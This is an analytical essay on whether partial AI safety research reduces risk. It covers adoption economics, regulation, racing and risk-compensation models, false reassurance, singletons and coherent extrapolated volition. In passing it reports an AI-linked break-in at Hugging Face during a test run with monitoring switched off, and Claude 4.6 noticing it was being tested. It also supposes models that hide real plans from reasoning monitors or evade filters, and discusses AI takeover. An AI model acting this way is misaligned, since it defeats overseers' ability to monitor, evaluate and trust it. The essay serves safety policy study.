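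Research can also raise the private benefit. Doubts about reliability and security are holding back sales of AI agents, according to the Singapore Consensus, so a safer agent should find more buyers. Public rankings can raise the private benefit too. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create reputational pressure against commercial incentives, and Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that its tracker will start a "race to the top". There isn't much evidence yet that customers choose models based on safety.

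The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.

Such conditions make sense if the safety cost includes sales lost to less careful rivals. Suppose that for the five developers above, a measure costs 10 million plus 4 million for each rival that goes without it. A adopts it at a cost of 26 million, since none of its four rivals has it. This lowers B's cost to 22 million, and B adopts it too. C would pay 18 million for a measure worth 13 million to it, so adoption stops at two developers.

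If research cuts the basic cost from 10 million to 3 million, C's cost falls to 11 million and it adopts. That lowers D's cost to 7 million, so D adopts too, leaving only E without the measure. The saving of 7 million has doubled the number of adopters from two to four, because each one makes the measure cheaper for the next. For the same reason, a leading company that abandons a pledge makes it more expensive for everyone else to keep theirs.

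Even clearly worthwhile countermeasures can take years to spread. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking whether someone has altered a file. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5 had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. If AI developers took as long, open models would overtake any countermeasure many times before most of the industry adopted it.

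Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice. The Hugging Face incident shows that this gap can exist within a single company, between the team that builds a monitor and the team that runs a test, and better monitors would not have helped if no one had switched them on.

### Giving governments something to require

Governments can only require a countermeasure that exists, and they need a way to check that developers have used it. A law against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would be hard to enforce if no one could measure how much a model helps. Research therefore often has to come before regulation, and it can be worth doing even when few developers would adopt the result by choice.

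The tests that developers run on their models are an example. Existing regulations and company commitments call for risk assessments, and the results help to determine whether a company can release a system that cost billions. But auditing is still immature, according to the Singapore Consensus. When Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its alignment. A government that made such a test compulsory would do little to improve safety.

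Better tests could strengthen some laws without new legislation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover, or up to 300 million dollars for a company with a turnover of 10 billion. If the chance of a full fine is one in ten, the expected penalty for that company is 30 million dollars.

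The Act's coverage has gaps. It presumes that a model belongs to this most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the European Commission can add others. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, well above that threshold. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 falls below it, at about 5.8 × 10^24, yet scored 148 on Epoch's index against 150 for GPT-5. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which seems to leave out internal models like the one behind the Hugging Face incident.

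American states have begun to legislate as well. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers large frontier developers with revenue above 500 million dollars. The fine for a first violation is at most 1 million dollars, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a product. If the law changes what these companies do, it will probably be more through publicity and fear of lawsuits than through fines.

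At the national level, the United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, make an internal team responsible for these controls, have outsiders assess them, and report the results to an independent board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord does not seem to go much further than what the leading companies had already promised.

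The accord did not bring in many new adopters either. Five of the six signatories were in the safety index, and these were the same five that had published or updated fuller frameworks. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral did not sign.

The accord could still matter later. It says that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense, and by then companies should know from experience which ones work. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Until now, such meetings have carried a legal risk, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on those grounds.

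It is still hard to tell whether official codes change developers' behaviour. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice tend to score slightly higher, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but this may only be because more open companies were readier to sign. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new criteria and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14, may explain part of the fall.

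Legal coverage does not guarantee good safety practice. Mistral is based in the EU and has signed the code, but it came last in the safety index. This route fails if no government with power over the holdouts acts, or if governments write a weak countermeasure into law and never strengthen it.

### Using safe systems for defence

Safe AI systems could reduce the harm that unsafe ones do, even if the developers of the unsafe ones never change their practices. Barak argues on Windows on Theory that the damage a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, for example, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He thinks humanity could likewise survive a hostile superintelligence if friendly ones had more resources.

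The argument assumes that defenders find each new danger before attackers use it. Evidence from computer security partly supports this assumption. The Singapore Consensus reports that new AI models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. If the careful developers have those models first, they can use the four to eight months before open models catch up to give software companies a chance to repair the flaws.

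However, Barak points out that finding a software flaw helps little without a system for sending trustworthy updates to the affected computers. Protecting people from disease is harder still, because a company can send out a software update overnight, but there is no equivalent for eight billion people. A safe AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give the injections.

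North Korea may also be a misleading comparison. Its leaders want to stay alive, so other countries can deter them with threats. A hostile AI might not care about its own survival, or it might hide copies of itself where no one could find them. A commenter on Barak's post also argued that the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to have risen through history, and that superintelligence could make it rise much faster. Barak's post had in effect already answered that technology helps defenders too and that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult. Neither of them can say whether weapons that no one has invented yet would favor attackers or defenders.

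Careful developers may also provide less defence than their share of computing power suggests. Suppose they own 90 per cent of the world's computing power and careless developers own the rest. The careful developers use 2 per cent of theirs for defence and sell the remainder to customers for other uses, while attackers get hold of a fifth of the careless developers' share. Defenders then have 1.8 per cent of the world's computing power and attackers have 2 per cent, even though careful developers own nine times as much as careless ones.

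Barak proposes that developers spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and protection. This would help, but competition would push the share down because developers could not use that computing power for other work. Defence by safe systems fails if attack takes far fewer resources than defence, if the defenders' lead is too short for them to act, or if no one pays for the defence.

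### Buying time

A countermeasure that prevents some failures gives people more time to do something better. The value of this extra time depends on how the danger changes in the meantime.

Commercial aviation is an encouraging precedent. Barak notes that deaths per kilometre travelled fell by a factor of roughly 100 in about 50 years, or about 9 per cent a year. Suppose that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 2 per cent and falls at the same rate. The total chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 20 per cent. If a partly adopted countermeasure halves the yearly risk from the start, the total falls to about 11 per cent. Because other improvements eventually end the danger, the countermeasure prevents almost half of the catastrophes rather than only postponing them.

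Barak himself doubts that AI will follow aviation, since developers do not have 50 years and a general-purpose system can go wrong in far more ways than an aircraft can. The danger could also grow as systems become more capable. If the yearly risk rises by 10 per cent a year, a countermeasure that halves it delays the return to the original level by about seven years. If the risk rises by 50 per cent a year, the delay is less than two years.

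A few years could be enough to put some useful safeguards in place. The Singapore Consensus lists research on computer hardware that would let companies, and perhaps states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets. Such hardware might make a treaty possible between governments that do not trust each other. Two years might also be enough to extend DNA screening to more suppliers or repair a large amount of old software.

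Time doesn't help if developers spend it mainly on making their systems more powerful. Bengio and colleagues found that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety work, while revenue from frontier models has grown by more than 400 per cent in a year. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used some time for safety. It paused part of its training, moved staff to security and alignment, and at the end of August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI says this came at significant cost and delayed its research, and a competitor that had not paused would have gained on it in those weeks.

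## Arguments that partial safety work is wasted or harmful

The five ways for safety research to pay off all assume that the research adds to what developers would have done anyway, and that nobody responds to it by taking more risk. Critics dispute both assumptions. Many of them are very worried about AI, and think that much of today's safety work does little about the worst dangers and that some of it makes them worse.

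### Work that companies would have done anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, because a model that harms people damages the brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that cares only about profit will spend money on safety until the next dollar would earn at least as much from making its models more capable. Economists call this an equilibrium, because the company has no reason to change its spending.

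If a charity pays for safety work that an AI company would otherwise buy, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, the company can spend the money on capability instead. Critics conclude that the charity has done roughly nothing for safety and has slightly subsidised the AI race. If the charity publishes the results, it subsidises every company that uses them.

How much a gift of safety work raises total safety work depends on how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. Suppose a company gets a benefit of 10√S from S million dollars' worth of safety work and 20√K from K million dollars' worth of capability work. With a budget of $100 million, it does best spending $20 million on safety and $80 million on capability. If a charity then supplies another $10 million worth of safety work, the company cuts its own safety spending to $12 million. Total safety work rises from $20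 million to $22 million, and capability work rises from $80 million to $88 million. In effect, only a fifth of the gift goes to safety, and none of it would if each extra dollar spent on capability were as useful as the one before.

A second equilibrium involves how worried people are. When AI systems visibly misbehave, companies, governments and the public worry more and put more effort into safety. Visible failures then become less common, so people relax and the effort falls again. Because this process responds only to danger people can see, they would put far too little effort into guarding against an AI that behaved well while secretly planning to do harm. The adjustment can also be late and sudden, as it was after the Hugging Face incident.

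If visible AI failures lead people to put more effort into safety, a charity that prevents such a failure just replaces the effort that would have followed it. The charity might even do harm if only a shocking incident could persuade governments to sign a treaty. This reasoning applies only while AI systems are too weak to take over the world, because people might not get a chance to learn from the failure of a stronger system.

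Critics who make this argument exempt work that companies have little commercial reason to fund and that doesn't suppress warning signs. Examples are ambitious research on aligning much more capable systems, methods of verifying a treaty, and political advocacy. They also accept that it matters who does the safety work inside a company, because someone who cares only about good test scores may hide a problem instead of solving it.

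The best reply to the first equilibrium is that it applies only to a company that would have paid for the work itself. In the earlier example of five developers, if a university had not published a filter, only A would have built its own, so the university's work just saved A money. But B, C and D would have had no filter, so the university's work did not replace anything they would have done.

Companies may also be far from any equilibrium. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which looks more like an oversight than a careful trade-off.

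The thermostat argument is harder to dismiss, because safety effort did rise after the Hugging Face incident. But this effect cancels out safety work completely only if people tolerate a fixed amount of visible trouble and keep adjusting their effort until they are back at that level. Rules can outlast the scare that produced them, and some safety work, such as testing models for hidden dangers, makes warning signs easier to see. Relying on a disaster to improve safety is also risky. The White House accord came two months after the incident and mostly repeated what the leading companies had already promised.

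### Racing and risk compensation

Safety work can also fail because developers compete. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI determines the outcome for everyone. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
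- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

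Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = µ / (en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

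When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A comfortable lead lets it be careful. In both cases s again cannot exceed 1. With µ set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
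|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

The race is safer when enmity is lower and when teams don't know how their capabilities compare. The second result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Extra teams usually add danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

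In the model, a developer that commits itself to total safety whatever the others do can still win, and can lead its rival to be more careful. The usual result assumes instead that all the teams reason alike. With two teams, µ and e both equal to 1, and no information about capability, each team normally chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team credibly commits to total safety, its rival does best by raising its own safety level to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take as much risk to win. The careful team still wins a third of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent.

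One developer's restraint can greatly reduce the risk of disaster in a race between two, but it does little in a crowded race. With four rivals, the careful team almost never wins and the others keep racing one another, so the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent.

In that model, the teams choose their safety levels but the technology stays the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines what happens when research makes the technology itself safer. Two states race to use it, and both learn more about it over time. At any point a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would also hurt its rival. A state that waits long enough masters the technology fully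 and can then use it without risk.

Making the powerful version safer reduces the chance that each use ends in disaster, but it also makes states more willing to use it, an effect called risk compensation. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always use their most powerful versions if the risk per use is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back until it catches up. Above about 20 per cent, the leader can hold back too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

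According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this happens when competitors are not already using the riskiest technologies. Fully autonomous weapons may be an example. Major military powers have held back from using them for fear of terrible mistakes, but a modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remain.

Enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous versions, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Rivals on better terms may be holding back, and a small safety improvement could tempt them to use more dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Another option is to make a weaker version safer, so that states choose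 it over the powerful one.

The best reply comes from Modeling Cooperation, which works on a closely related model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe developed with two others. Its *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* points out that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risk, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition between AI developers could wipe out all of the gain. In the related model, however, total risk rises only under two restrictive assumptions, one of which is that the improvement works equally at all levels of performance. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Its judgement suggests that safety improvements raise total risk only in special cases, though it does not refute the numerical example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which comes from a different model. Neither model is based on data about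 how AI developers behave.

Developers that already push performance as far as they practically can cannot turn extra safety into extra speed, so the whole gain goes to safety. This is a problem for partial adoption because safety research does the most good at careless developers, which are the least likely to use it. Careful developers will use it, but they also have room to take more risk. For instance, when OpenAI held back a large training run because of safety concerns, better safeguards would presumably have let the run go ahead sooner.

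### Failing later and harder

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. The paper suggests counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
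2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to safety in general. For example, sterilising scalpels doesn't obviously help them become more dangerous, so the argument gives surgeons no reason to stop.

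The first premise sounds too strong, but the argument can hold even if the premise is not certain. Suppose that without safety measures an early failure kills 10,000 people and ends the danger, and that with them a later failure might kill 10 million. The measures then reduce expected deaths only if they have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of preventing the later failure.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. In one, optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the innermost tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if powerful AI improved safety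 enough to match the danger on average, a brief lapse could be catastrophic.

Mitigators reject the second premise. They accept that AI will sometimes fail and want to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. Mitigation could also delay failures until AI is more powerful. However, they concede that some measures are like handles attached to the rock, which make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. With handles, she may climb higher and still be better off.

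The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, challenges the focus on the first failure. One version is that people would learn more from a larger failure. They answer, by analogy with climbing, that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. Another version is that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. They consider this too speculative to rely on.

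A third version is more troublesome for Cappelen and colleagues. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much larger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be as sure of later AI disasters as we are of the terrorist's later attacks, and that an early disaster might lead people to protect themselves against the next one. They add that if AI seems safe it will attract more funding, which could make the worst disaster happen sooner. They admit that the overall effect of safety measures in this kind of case is complicated.

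Much depends on whether an early failure would stop developers from building more powerful AI. An injured climber goes home, but other developers might carry on after an AI disaster. If they would build equally powerful systems anyway, preventing the early disaster saves lives without making anything worse later. The AI industry carried on after the Hugging Face incident, although that incident fell far short of the paper's threshold for a failure.

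Partial adoption also weakens the third premise. One developer's safety measures delay only its own failures. If early, limited disasters are useful as warnings, developers that ignore safety are still likely to cause them.

As for the first premise, failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk of failure doesn't shrink fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues would say that safety can't keep improving that fast as AI grows more powerful, and nobody has shown that it can. Their argument is most convincing against measures that only postpone failure, such as a filter that hides the symptoms of bad goals until the system is strong enough to get around it.

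### False reassurance

Some critics argue that safety teams do harm by making an AI company look more responsible than it is. Customers, investors and governments can all restrain the company, but they act on how safe its systems seem to them. The critics also think a general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anyone to make it safe at the current pace of development. Makers of cars and medical devices achieve safety largely by designing each product for a narrow use, which a general-purpose AI doesn't have. On this view, a safety team barely changes the danger but weakens public support for restrictions that could have reduced it.

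The argument works only if the lost restrictions would have reduced risk by more than the safety team does directly. Suppose a strict law would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. A company's safety team cuts it by 1 point but makes the law 20 percentage points less likely to pass. The lower chance of a law adds 2 points of risk, so the team raises the risk by 1 point overall. If the team makes the law only 5 percentage points less likely, it lowers the risk by half a point. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities.

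The forum post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes a related argument. Company leaders and policymakers can understand legible problems, so they are unlikely to release an AI while one remains unsolved. They overlook illegible problems or find them hard to grasp, and may release the AI anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release but leaves the illegible ones in place. The post concludes that, for someone worried about human extinction, such work may have little value or even do harm, much like work that makes AI more capable. One commenter broadly agreed but was not very worried that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence.

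Nobody would buy a household robot that sometimes sets fire to the curtains, so its maker has to fix the fault before selling millions. Fixing each fault makes the world safer if the robot's dangerous tendencies all show up gradually. But if one of them appears only when the robot becomes much more intelligent, fixing the earlier faults helps put that hidden danger into millions of homes.

The weakest premise in the argument about legible problems is that leaders won't release a system until they have solved the problems they can see. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert, and a company that fears its competitors may release a system with known faults. If it would release the system anyway, fixing those faults is a gain.

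A good reply to the argument about safety teams is that most customers and regulators can't tell a strong team from a weak one, so a weak team reassures them almost as much. Once a company has a team to advertise, better work by that team mainly improves actual safety. Companies can still exploit the team's reputation, but making its research worse would do little to stop them.

Some safety work makes AI look less safe, as when the Future of Life Institute gave three companies failing grades in its index. Even if no current method could control a superintelligence, a method that works for a few more years might be enough to get useful safety research out of AI systems. Critics who think general-purpose AI cannot be made safe would see those years as more time for companies to build something worse.

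### Telling helpful work from harmful work

Two questions help sort these cases: does the work change what people do beyond what their incentives would have led them to do anyway, and does it keep working as AI systems become more capable?

A charity that pays to teach a chatbot not to insult customers wastes its money, because companies that want to keep their customers will do this without help, and a chatbot's good manners are almost no evidence of what a much stronger system would do. The charity probably does little harm, though.

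Safety work is more dangerous when it changes how developers behave and then stops working. Suppose a company lets its AI agents work without human supervision because it has a monitor that reads their written reasoning. If a later model learns to leave its real plans out of what it writes, the company will have given more freedom to a system it can no longer monitor. The company would have been safer without the monitor if it would otherwise have kept human supervision. If it would have removed supervision anyway, the monitor did some good while it worked.

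Hardware that lets countries prove they are keeping a commitment looks better on both counts. Companies have little commercial reason to develop it, and it could enable a treaty that governments would otherwise refuse to sign. It also checks how people use chips rather than a model's goals, so a more capable model does not automatically defeat it, though such a model might help a government cheat.

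The effect of safety work can vary from one developer to another. A published filter for training data makes a large difference at a company that would otherwise have had none, but little at one that would have built its own. The filter's effect should hold up well if someone tries to retrain the model, but a system capable of original research might work out for itself what the filter removed. Even if alignment lasts, several AIs that each serve their owners faithfully could still do harm by competing with one another.

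Researchers can't fully answer the second question in advance, because the more capable systems don't exist yet. But they can try the same technique on increasingly capable models and see whether it gets weaker. Apollo Research's trouble with Claude 4.6 suggests that tests of behaviour may already be getting weaker as models become more capable.

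## What a friendly singleton is, and what it is not

A friendly singleton would protect people even from developers who ignore safety measures. It need not be a machine or run anyone's life, despite what the name suggests.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

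To be a singleton, an agency must be able both to protect itself and to govern. A hidden computer network that nobody could destroy but that couldn't change a tax rate would not be a singleton, nor would a world parliament that set every tax but had to disband whenever a large army told it to.

| Case | Can it stop every challenger? | Does it control the main features of its domain? | Singleton? |
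|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Yes, if no region or army can break away | Yes | Yes |
| World dictatorship | Yes, if no coup can succeed | Yes | Yes |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Yes, if breaking the code never pays | Only if the code is detailed enough | Possibly |
| Convergence of values | Yes, if nobody comes to want something else | Only if the shared goals lead to joint action | Possibly |
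| United Nations today | No, five members can veto action against themselves | No, it cannot tax people or move borders | No |
| Cartel of AI companies | No, governments can break it up | No | No |
| World government with independent space colonies | No, a colony could become a rival | Only on Earth | No |

The moral code is the strangest of these because nobody is in charge. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Suppose each follower gives up 4 units of benefit and receives favours worth 10 units if everyone else follows the code, or proportionally less if fewer people do. A person then gains by joining once more than 40 per cent of other people have joined, and the rest can be drawn in by self-interest. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. He also counts a world in which all advanced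 cultures come to share the same basic goals as a singleton.

A definition of a singleton that includes a shared moral code may be too broad. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Singletons rule ok* (2008), a reader named Russell objected that if a shared moral code is enough, we already live in a singleton. It isn't quite enough, since countries that share many norms still arm themselves against each other and invade their neighbours. But Russell's objection is a useful warning, because evidence that the world's values are converging would be evidence for one kind of singleton and have almost no bearing on whether a single AI will take control.

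The last case in the table shows that whether something is a singleton depends on who else is within reach. The universe could contain several singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect one another, but a colony on Mars is close enough to matter. The blog post *AI Reading Group Thoughts (1/?)* makes a similar point about a "tipping point AI", one that can prevent others from building AIs or lets its controller do so. How capable such an AI must be depends on whether people have already colonised Mars when it arrives.

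Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that no agency could have the first of Bostrom's powers, because some threats may destroy every possible agency, whatever it does. The heat death of the universe would leave no usable energy for thinking. A collapse of the vacuum, if physics allows one, would spread at the speed of light and could destroy everything in its path.

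Taken literally, "any threat" is too strong, so the objection succeeds, but it does little damage to the idea. Technically Exists defines these threats as ones that no agency can bring about, so they don't include rebels, foreign armies or rival AIs. A singleton that could defeat all of those would still be supreme until the stars went out. The definition need only require that a singleton can prevent every threat that some agency could prevent.

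Even that is an ideal. An actual world government might face a 1 in 10,000 chance of overthrow each year, which would give it about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. It makes more sense to ask how secure an agency is, and for how long, than to insist on perfect security.

### Power that falls short

A monopoly is the only seller of something. A company that made all the world's advanced chips could charge enormous prices, but it would still have to obey courts and pay taxes. A hegemon is a state so strong that other states usually go along with it. Those states can still refuse, form alliances or build weapons of their own, so the hegemon's supremacy is not secure.

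A first mover is whoever gets somewhere first. Their lead may last, or it may vanish within months, for example if open models catch up. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Even this doesn't make the holder a singleton, because the holder may not use it. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in his 2008 post, defining a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the *option* of becoming a singleton. Whether they take that option, and what they do with it, depends on what they want.

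The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Whether this monopoly gave it a decisive strategic advantage is debatable, but it did not produce a singleton. American officials proposed putting the technology under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

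The magazine also reports Bostrom's view that an AI might not show the same restraint as a human government. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because the loss would hurt them more than the gain would help. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources equally would accept that bet at anything better than even odds. Yudkowsky argued that some possible minds could take over the world but would not kill people or tell them how to live.

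It also matters who controls a dominant AI. If a government can redirect it or switch it off, the government is the agency at the top and the AI is its instrument. Some writers blur this distinction. In *The Singleton Paradox*, the military strategist Zweibelson (2023) discusses an AI that would be a singleton for the defence of whichever nation or group built it. He warns of a war between those who have a working singleton and those still developing one. On Bostrom's definition, nobody has a singleton yet if the outcome of that war is in any doubt.

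### One agency at the top, many below

A singleton could contain many different people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It might guarantee security or perform some other minimal task of government, and otherwise leave people alone. He warns against assuming it would be rigid, unimaginative or eager to expand its powers, because those are habits of large human bureaucracies.

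He is right that a singleton need not meddle, but by definition it must be able to control taxes and territory. Only its goals, or whatever rules bind it, keep a restrained singleton from abandoning that restraint. The case for such a singleton therefore depends heavily on its being friendly.

### Friendly to whom?

A dominant AI could be friendly in at least three senses. It could do what its makers want, do what humanity would want on reflection, or enforce a few rules and otherwise leave decisions to people.

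Suppose a company builds the dominant AI, and a small country then decides to tax the company heavily. An AI that serves its makers blocks the tax if they tell it to. An AI that enforces only a ban on war and mass killing allows the tax, because a tax is neither. The third AI's response depends on what people would think about the tax if they were wiser and better informed, which is hard to know in advance.

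An AI that serves its makers might treat everyone well, but only as long as its makers choose to be generous. For that reason, even one that obeys them perfectly is not a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the programmers of a Friendly AI deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. He imagined advising al-Qaeda terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present values and to take everyone else's wishes into account. They would want to give him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it himself.

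#### Humanity's extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but disappoint him. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky called this informed choice Fred's "volition".

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong in the extrapolation:

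- Spread means that the result is unpredictable, for example because it depends on a choice a person hasn't made yet.
- Muddle means that the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. It would also need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI would have good reason to stop anyone from destroying it but little reason to fill people's lives with it now. Yudkowsky had second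 thoughts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad first design.

Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might call for a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all, and the system would then replace itself or shut down. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

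The main difficulty is that people's extrapolated wishes might converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to be kind. The other 80 per cent could vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the majority. They could also exclude the 20 per cent from later decisions.

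The programmers could prevent this by writing a list of rights into the AI, but they would then be imposing their own values on everyone, which CEV is meant to avoid. Yudkowsky's compromise was to let the programmers, or a trusted person he called the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome and refuse to start the AI, but not edit the outcome. He would have allowed the programmers about three attempts at a design. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, which is small compared with writing the rules.

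This limits the programmers' power without removing it. They still choose the method of extrapolation, and Yudkowsky accepted that different methods might lead to different results. They also choose whose minds to include at first. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes decide about chimpanzees, which is arguably unfair to chimpanzees. The forum post *Time to think about ASI constitutions* raises the similar question of how a founding document for a superintelligence could avoid resting purely on human interests. CEV is probably the fairest of the three standards in its aims, but nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation or whether human wishes would converge.

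#### A few background rules

A more modest artificial superintelligence (ASI) would keep the peace and leave most questions open. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) borrows the idea from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. That state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its own monopoly on force, and does little else.

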